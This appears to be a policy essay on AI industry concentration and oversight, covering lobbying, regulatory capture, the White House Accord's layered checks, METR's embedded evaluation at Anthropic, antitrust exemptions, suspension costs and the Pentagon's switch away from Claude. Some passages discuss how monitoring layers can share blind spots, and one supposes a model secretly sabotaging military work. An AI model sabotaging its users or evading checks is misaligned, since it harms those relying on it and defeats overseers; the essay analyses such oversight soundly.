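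*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, spread money among candidates who were likely to win, to reward their loyalty and improve its own record. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such committees get much of their power from politicians' fear of them, so the losses should reduce that power. Spending in safe seats could still earn AI donors some attention and goodwill in Congress, which election results can't measure.

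The contest between Leading the Future and Public First is the best current example of AI companies' interests working against each other, but it depends heavily on Anthropic. If Anthropic merged with OpenAI or changed its position, Public First could lose much of its support, and total political spending might fall while opposition to weaker rules disappeared. With six developers, at least one is more likely to see an advantage in stricter rules and pay to promote them.

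Rivalry gives less protection on matters where the developers agree. AI labs were lobbying on antitrust in the autumn of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). An antitrust exemption that let frontier developers coordinate on safety would be available to all of them, so none has an obvious reason to pay for a campaign against it. Well-funded opposition would probably have to come from others, such as investors in smaller AI companies that the exemption might leave out.

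## How companies that supply the expertise come to write the rules

Developers can also influence regulators without spending money on politics, because regulators need their help to understand the technology. Suppose an official is drafting a rule on how quickly a company must be able to shut down its AI agents. She asks the engineers who run such agents, and they say anything under an hour would be impractical. They may sincerely believe this, because they built their systems around slow shutdowns and nobody has asked them for anything faster. If she then sets the limit at one hour, the industry will have written its own standard.

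The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for people who know more. In AI, they often turn to the dominant companies, which have interests of their own.

### How much agreement among companies is worth

An official who can't test a claim can still ask several companies whether it is true. Suppose she starts out thinking that the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, every company will confirm it. If it is false but convenient, each company has a 60 per cent chance of confirming it anyway. Once *N* independent companies have all confirmed the claim, the probability that it is true is

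1/(1 + 0.6^*N*)

The figure is 96 per cent with six companies, 82 per cent with three, 74 per cent with two and 63 per cent with one. Agreement among two or three companies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six.

The formula works only if the companies answer independently. If they have agreed on an answer, or if their engineers all learned the same methods and share blind spots, six confirmations may be no more informative than one. Meetings between developers can deprive an overseer of as much information as mergers would, even if the meetings also make AI safer.

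One good outside expert can replace several companies. If a university laboratory had only a 10 per cent chance of confirming a false claim, its confirmation alone would raise the probability that the claim was true to 91 per cent, slightly more than confirmation from four companies would. But few universities can afford to train frontier models, so the laboratory might need a developer's permission to run the test.

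### Staff who move between companies and government

Governments can also hire people from the industry. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. People also move from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic.

A former engineer knows which questions to ask and can recognise a misleading answer. He may also have friends at his old company, share its assumptions or hope to go back.

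Research on other regulators gives mixed results. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This is hard to explain if banks mainly hire regulators to reward leniency, and easier to explain if strict enforcement makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable. But Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

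Having fewer developers probably makes the problem worse. An official who angers one of six developers could still work for the other five, but with only two developers, one would be left. However, having worked in an industry doesn't settle how someone will regulate it. Tom Wheeler led trade associations for the American cable and mobile phone industries before he chaired the Federal Communications Commission. In 2015, under his leadership, the commission adopted internet rules that both industries fought.

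### Studies of AI companies' influence on policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of capture in American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts most often named these channels.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
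| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and arguing for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
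| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most of these channels depend at least partly on knowledge or prestige, and a company could use several of them without trying to mislead anyone. The experts mainly worried that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that gave some goals too much weight. So a company that asks for no rules may be seeking capture as much as one that asks for licensing.

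The counts reflect the opinions of 17 people and don't measure how much any channel changed policy. Experts can also notice public campaigns more easily than private briefings, which may have lowered information management's ranking.

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, attributes AI's particular susceptibility to capture to rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources. A merger would directly increase only the concentration of resources, but it would also make the information asymmetry harder to overcome, because regulators would have one fewer source of information. It wouldn't necessarily affect how fast the technology changes, and a slow regulator could still fall behind in an industry of fifty developers.

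*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might invent a good test for whether a model helps people make weapons. Regulators might adopt the test because nothing better exists, and passing it could gradually become the definition of a safe model. The developer would then have decided what regulators look for, and it may have little reason to invent a test that its own models would fail.

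### What companies tell regulators in public

When an American federal agency plans a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them. If companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, some of it should appear in those comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which cut the total from 13,698 to 2,664, and then used AI models to find every source the remaining comments cited.

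Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four, compared with about ten for a university's. Government bodies and civil society groups also cited more than twice as many as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

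Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study accounted for 55 per cent of it, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

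Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which companies bury an agency in studies. But a citation count can't detect influence like that in the shutdown example, because engineers who are the only people with the relevant data have nothing to cite. The study's business category also includes far more than frontier developers, and the study doesn't cover private meetings, testimony to Congress or the media.

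It also does not measure which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. However, a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, partly so the rule will survive in court.

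### The White House Accord

In the White House Accord, the government left the companies to check themselves and to develop standards together. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

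- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
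- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

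A check is stronger when the company doesn't choose the checker, doesn't pay for the work and isn't the only one to hear the result. The Accord does poorly by these standards.

| Layer | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | The company | The board committee |
| Internal checking team | The company | The company | The board committee |
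| Outside auditor | The company | The company or the auditor's own funders | The board committee, and the public if the company agrees |
| Board committee | The board or shareholders | The company | The rest of the company's leadership |

Internal controls are still worth having, because only the company can watch its systems at all hours. An internal checking team can also catch mistakes that engineers might be too embarrassed to report. But a chief executive who wants to release a model can overrule both the controls and the team.

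The board committee has more authority, at least on paper, but its independence depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. At a company with many small shareholders, directors have more freedom from the chief executive, but investors may still object if safety work delays a profitable product.

Four layers may also be less safe than they sound. If each layer independently missed a fifth of problems, only about one problem in 600 would get past all four. But if all four relied on the same monitoring records, and those records left out 10 per cent of problems, at least one problem in ten would escape every layer. The outside auditor can prevent this only by collecting some evidence of its own, which requires deep access.

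#### Anthropic's outside evaluators

The clearest example of outside evaluation in practice is at Anthropic. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access comparable to an employee's. The team had six members, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The Accord probably had little to do with this, since Amodei had promised it more than two weeks before the signing.

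METR had been working inside Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, compared with the 144 hours outside investigators spent at OpenAI's offices. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

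METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions.

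Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable in a race, and it shows one way competition makes public scrutiny harder. A single developer would have less commercial reason for secrecy, but there would be no rival to question what it published. A regulator could avoid this problem by reading the full evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do.

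The redactions matter because the public and private accounts can differ. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it sounded much more confident than the private report.

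METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but said that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without METR, Anthropic alone would have written the threshold, held the evidence and judged whether the models had crossed it.

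Critics doubt that METR can be a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence that these ties haven't softened its judgement, but it doesn't answer the point about authority.

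Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture could supply far more staff than METR, but it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may not want to frighten its other customers. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to pay for them.

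#### Plans for common standards

*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the six signatories were working on different versions of self-regulation in October. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also reportedly planning a standards body that would start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Critics feared that the body would leave out smaller companies and developers of open models.

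The government hasn't withdrawn completely. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, though he named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Weeks later, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional".

Common standards would make the companies easier to compare. But a company that helps write a standard can steer it towards what the company already does well. And once the companies have agreed among themselves on what is practical, a regulator who consults them separately will probably get the same answer from all six.

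### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including AI developers that want to coordinate on safety. Two bakeries, for example, may share a method for finding glass in flour, but they may not agree to bake fewer loaves, even if they say that overwork causes mistakes. AI companies' proposals range from sharing safety methods to limiting output, and much of the dispute comes from treating these proposals as one request.

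Information about threats is the easiest case. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Mills describes it as a narrow exemption for AI labs, aimed at national security threats and at distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. The sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would remain. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

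In September, Amodei asked the government either to mediate talks between companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He acknowledged that some of the coordination needed to pace AI progress would be legally difficult without government support. Nine days later, OpenAI proposed international technical standards led by the United States.

The companies' private requests may have gone further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors. It had accepted their promise to police themselves, but it was unwilling to let them agree on a pace of development.

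#### The case against an exemption

Smaller rivals expect to lose from these plans. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called them a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs define the industry's rules. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the harm he describes is plausible. Suppose two leading developers each plan to spend $40 billion on training next year, mostly to keep up with each other. If they agree to halve their budgets, each saves $20 billion without losing customers to the other, so both gain even if the slower pace does nothing for safety.

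Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, questioned the companies' sincerity. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports his complaint that they ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. A company might want both a law and a temporary agreement until the law passes. But the two would affect the company's power very differently, because a regulator can refuse to relax a law when the company finds it inconvenient.

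Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but their essay also sets out a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* focuses on the need to make AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. An exemption alone wouldn't do that, because it removes a legal obstacle without giving the companies any duty to the public.

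Responding to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and that METR has nothing similar behind it. Karpf also thinks that a company's moral concerns are unreliable when they conflict with its interests, and notes that Amodei's worries about AI did not lead him to delay Anthropic's public offering.

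#### The case for legal protection

Supporters of an exemption reply that current law can discourage cooperation that would help everyone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources as ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies may avoid all of these if they fear an investigation. An essay in Lawfare adds that even a perceived threat can deter a cautious company, and suggests legal safe harbours modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

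The legal risk is greatest for an agreement to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. The legal question could have practical consequences because, as an essay in Lawfare notes, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

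The risk is smaller for ordinary safety work. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November debate organised by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, included the view that existing antitrust principles can already accommodate genuine, narrow cooperation and that no exemption is needed. Clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies might be enough for companies that want to share test methods or warn each other about an attack. But guidance gives less protection than a law, because states and private companies can bring their own antitrust cases.

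Competitors can also legally seek a shared limit on the pace of AI development without an antitrust exemption. American law generally lets them campaign together for legislation, and they can all obey any limit Congress sets. They need an exemption mainly if they want to set the limit themselves. Amodei's best reply is that AI moves much faster than Congress, so an agreement between companies might be the only limit available in time. This is a good argument for a temporary exemption with a public body involved, but a weak one for a broad and permanent exemption.

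### When a company is right about a rule that benefits it

A rule can benefit a company and still be a good rule. In the 1980s DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It resisted regulation for years, but in 1986, when it stood to profit from substitutes, it began supporting international limits. The limits helped DuPont and protected the ozone layer. Governments had good reason to believe the limits were necessary because scientists outside the company had measured the damage.

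Fair public rules can also reduce a company's power. VandeHei and Allen describe how, with the federal government largely hands-off, AI companies are now deciding how to check their own systems and even how to share their future wealth. Rejecting every rule that a leading developer supports would leave those decisions with the companies. Amodei wants mandatory testing, and would let the government either run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private testers. Anthropic would then no longer be completely free to choose who checks it.

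*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two more reasons to doubt that AI companies would capture their regulator. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and that many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would also try to influence a central AI regulator. The first claim looks weaker after the requests for an exemption in 2026. The second is still a useful warning, since a regulator that resisted every developer could give in to professions that want protection from AI.

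Political scientists have long warned that a rule doesn't prove capture just because it matches what a company wanted. It helps to ask whether the rule binds the companies that shaped it, whether they bear its costs as much as new entrants do, and whether someone outside the industry can enforce it.

| Proposal | Does it bind the leading developers? | Who bears the cost? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
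| White House Accord | Only morally | The companies that signed | The companies themselves |
| Banks–Schiff bill | No, it lifts a restriction on them | Customers and rivals, if companies misuse it | Antitrust agencies and courts, for conduct outside the exemption |
| Amodei's testing law | Yes | Every developer above a compute threshold | The government, which could block a release |

Amodei's proposal does best of the three, but its testing costs could burden small companies much more than large ones. If testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while a new company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Lawmakers could reduce this gap by scaling fees to revenue, but they couldn't safely exempt a small company that had trained a dangerous model.

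A company can also help write a rule that requires only what it already does. If a developer already runs a test that costs $20 million, a law requiring the test costs it nothing more but raises its rivals' expenses. In November, Amodei presented five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, along with steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them. Those steps show that Anthropic is willing to take on some of the burden before its rivals do, but they also mean that a law copying its current practices would require the fewest changes from Anthropic. A regulator would learn more about the company's motives by proposing a requirement that Anthropic doesn't yet meet, such as giving an outside body the unredacted evidence and the power to act on it.

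## When a developer is too necessary to punish

The power to act on evidence helps only if an overseer can use it without causing too much harm. Suspension is usually a regulator's strongest threat, but it is a weak one against an indispensable company because suspension would hurt the company's users too much. How much it would hurt them depends largely on whether other companies can take over the work.

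### What a suspension costs

Suppose *N* developers of equal size supply all the frontier AI that people use, and each could expand its output by 20 per cent at short notice. If a regulator suspends one, the others can replace part of what it supplied. The share of the total service that users lose is

(1 − 0.2(*N* − 1))/*N*

or zero if the rivals have capacity to spare. To turn this into money, suppose that the whole service is worth $1 billion a week to its users and that the suspension lasts four weeks.

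| Companies | Share of service lost | Cost of a four-week suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 0% | $0 |
| 5 | 4% | $160 million |
| 4 | 10% | $400 million |
| 3 | 20% | $800 million |
| 2 | 40% | $1.6 billion |
| 1 | 100% | $4 billion |

If the regulator expects the suspension to prevent $500 million of harm, it will suspend a developer in an industry of four but not in an industry of three. The developers can make the same calculation, so in an industry of three they have less reason to fear the regulator, even if it never announces that it has given up on suspensions.

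The last step barely improved detection in the hours model, but it is the most damaging here because it raises the loss from 40 per cent of the service to all of it.

The 20 per cent figure matters a great deal. If each developer can expand by a fraction *k*, rivals can fully replace a suspended company when *N* is at least 1 + 1/*k*. That means eleven companies if *k* is 10 per cent, but only three if it is 50 per cent. Developers that are already short of chips may have very little to spare. But a suspended developer's chips would be idle, and if a regulator could make it rent them to its rivals, much less of the service would be lost.

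The result also changes when developers differ in size. For example, one developer might have 75 per cent of the market and five others 5 per cent each. If the regulator suspends the largest, the small developers can together add only 5 percentage points, so 70 per cent of the service is lost. If it suspends a small one, the remaining developers can replace all of the lost service. The regulator might therefore be strict with the small developers and lenient with the largest.

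#### When customers can't move

Spare capacity only helps customers who can switch. A hospital that has spent a year fitting one developer's model to its records may need months to test another, even one that is just as good.

Suppose half of each developer's customers couldn't switch during a four-week suspension. Suspending one of six developers would then cut total service by 8 per cent instead of not at all. With three developers the loss would still be 20 per cent, because the two rivals could serve only 40 per cent of the suspended company's customers anyway. So lock-in increases the loss mainly in industries with many developers, where rivals could otherwise serve all of the suspended company's customers.

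An exclusive contract is worse, because an agency that buys all its AI from one company is in the bottom row of the table no matter how many other companies there are. An agency that already runs two models side by side can drop one in an afternoon if the other can handle the extra work.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

The best-known case of a company that may have been too necessary to punish comes from accounting. The law requires large public companies to have an auditor, and at the start of 2002 five firms audited nearly all of them.

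In March 2002 federal prosecutors indicted one of the five, Arthur Andersen, for shredding documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

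CorpWatch's 2005 column *KPMG Partners Lucked Out* explains why an indictment can destroy an accounting firm before any trial. Partners and clients leave, and some states withdraw its licence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, bars convicted firms from practising before it, so few boards would ask shareholders to approve an auditor that might soon be barred. The column also argues that Andersen would have failed even without its indictment, because settlements over Enron and several other bad audits would have used up its capital. The indictment may therefore have affected how and when Andersen collapsed more than whether it did.

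The four remaining firms took over Andersen's business. An unpublished paper by Emilie Feldman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, estimated that this added 455 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A merger of two firms with 15 per cent each would add about as much. According to the column, antitrust guidelines would have ruled out any increase above 50 points if the firms had bought the business rather than gained it through Andersen's collapse. One part of the Justice Department had caused a level of concentration that another part would probably have sued to prevent.

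#### The 2005 settlement

Three years later, prosecutors had a strong case against one of the four survivors. On 29 August 2005, KPMG admitted to a fraud that had created at least $11 billion in false tax losses for wealthy clients. The losses cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. KPMG had sold the tax shelters behind these losses despite its own tax experts' warnings that the shelters were close to frivolous, and had hidden them from the IRS.

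Prosecutors filed a criminal charge but agreed to drop it at the end of 2006 if KPMG kept to certain terms. This arrangement is called a deferred prosecution agreement. KPMG had to:

- pay $456 million, made up of $228 million in restitution for lost taxes, $128 million in fees it had earned on the shelters and $100 million in civil fines;
- close two tax practices, including one that advised wealthy individuals, and stop selling pre-packaged tax products;
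- accept a monitor, the former SEC chairman Richard Breeden, for three years, followed by two years of IRS monitoring;
- cooperate with the investigation of its former staff.

Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said the agreement made KPMG take responsibility "while protecting innocent workers and others from the consequences of a conviction", and spoke of avoiding "collateral consequences wherever possible". He did not mention the number of accounting firms in either remark.

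The claim that KPMG was too necessary to charge comes from commentators. The CorpWatch column says that the government "didn't dare" charge KPMG because an indictment would have left too few large firms. This is plausible, since Gonzales's "others" could include the companies that KPMG audited. But prosecutors who had watched Andersen's employees lose their jobs would have had a reason to hold back even with twenty large firms. Compliance Week also described KPMG as the latest of a growing list of organisations to reach such deals, so prosecutors were already making them with defendants outside accounting. The shortage of auditors probably strengthened KPMG's position, but the public statements don't establish that it decided the outcome.

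#### Whether the settlement was a real sanction

In a statement on the day of the settlement, the SEC's chief accountant called the penalties "appropriately significant" (SEC, 2005). The CorpWatch column called the deal a bargain. Using a trade journal's estimates, it put the penalty at about $276,000 per partner, against annual after-tax profits of about $470,000 per partner. The penalty for a fraud that ran for years was therefore roughly seven months' profit.

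Whether losing seven months' profit deters a firm depends on its chance of getting caught. KPMG's total payment was about 3.6 times its fees from the four shelters. Ignoring other costs, a firm planning a similar scheme would expect to make money if it put its chance of getting caught below 28 per cent. For tax shelters that a firm deliberately hides, the chance might well be that low.

Prosecutors also charged individuals, who can be punished without closing a firm. They charged nine people in August 2005 and had charged 19 by October, including KPMG's former deputy chairman, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment of 19 Individuals Filed in KPMG Criminal Tax Fraud Case* (2005). But in 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG employees because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying their legal fees.

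The settlement was therefore a limited sanction, and the threat behind it was weaker than it looked. If KPMG had broken the agreement, prosecutors could have revived the criminal charge, but an indictment in 2006 would have endangered the firm just as much as one in 2005, and its collapse would have left the same three rivals.

An overseer of three AI developers could copy most of KPMG's settlement. Fines, monitors, charges against executives and lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI all leave the service running. But the overseer might not be able to separate the offence from the essential service. KPMG's tax shelters were a sideline, so the firm could close two tax practices while its auditors kept working. If an AI developer's main model is dangerous, that model is also the essential service.

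### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to do without Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The government objected to the company's insistence on limits on how the military could use its models, so the case is weak evidence of how regulators treat careless companies. But it is still the best available test of how quickly a large customer can replace one frontier developer with others.

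Anthropic was the first AI company to serve the American military in classified systems, according to Amodei (Fortune (2026)). In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two sides then failed to agree on terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

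On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. This went much further than ending a contract, because the label restricts military contractors from doing business with a company. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts.

#### Two courts, two answers

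Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety and that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and one of the two supply chain risk designations. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may refuse a supplier's terms, but a government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for offering them.

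On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, made under the other law, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also raised the prospect of an over-restricted model shutting down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and said it was considering an appeal.

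Both courts were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, which didn't require them to decide whether the military could manage without Claude. It took longer to find that out.

#### Seven months to switch

The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after declaring it a risk. Claude was part of Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). It planned to remove all of Anthropic's products by the end of August, but missed that date because Claude was inside several systems (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

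On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to BBC News Mundo (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

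Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact. The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models like Nvidia's Nemotron, and people who build applications can choose among them (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

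Both men had reasons to make the switch sound easy, since Michael had helped impose it and Palantir sells the software that makes switching possible. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But he attributed the difference to the lack of agents and email access on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, so his complaint isn't evidence that the replacement models are worse. Nobody has published a comparison of the military's work before and after the change.

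#### Who depended on whom

At the start, the Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic. For classified work, the Pentagon was in the bottom row of the suspension table, although several other American companies sold comparable models. It was able to end this dependence only because those companies existed, and doing so took seven months. That delay is tolerable in a contract dispute. But if the Pentagon had discovered that Claude was secretly sabotaging its work, for much of that time it would have had to choose between running a compromised system and doing without one.

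Anthropic also depended on the government, but hardly at all for revenue. The $200 million contract was worth about 0.02 per cent of the company's $965 billion valuation in mid-2026. The designation hurt because it affected business with other customers. Anthropic said that it had lost billions of dollars in business and that its reputation had suffered before its planned public offering. The damage did not cripple the company, which raised about $81 billion in November in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

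The government wasn't united either. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A developer that loses one department's support can still be useful to another, and may find an ally there.

The dispute also complicates the case for having many developers. Competitors make it easier for an overseer to punish a careless company, but here they let a government drop a company for insisting on safety limits. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, do without or force the company to give way. With three rivals available, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. A developer's restrictions on its customers will hold only if most of its competitors impose them too, or if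 the law requires them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, in the middle of this dispute, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

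The suspension lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests, the government relaxed the controls, and customers had Fable 5 back by 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

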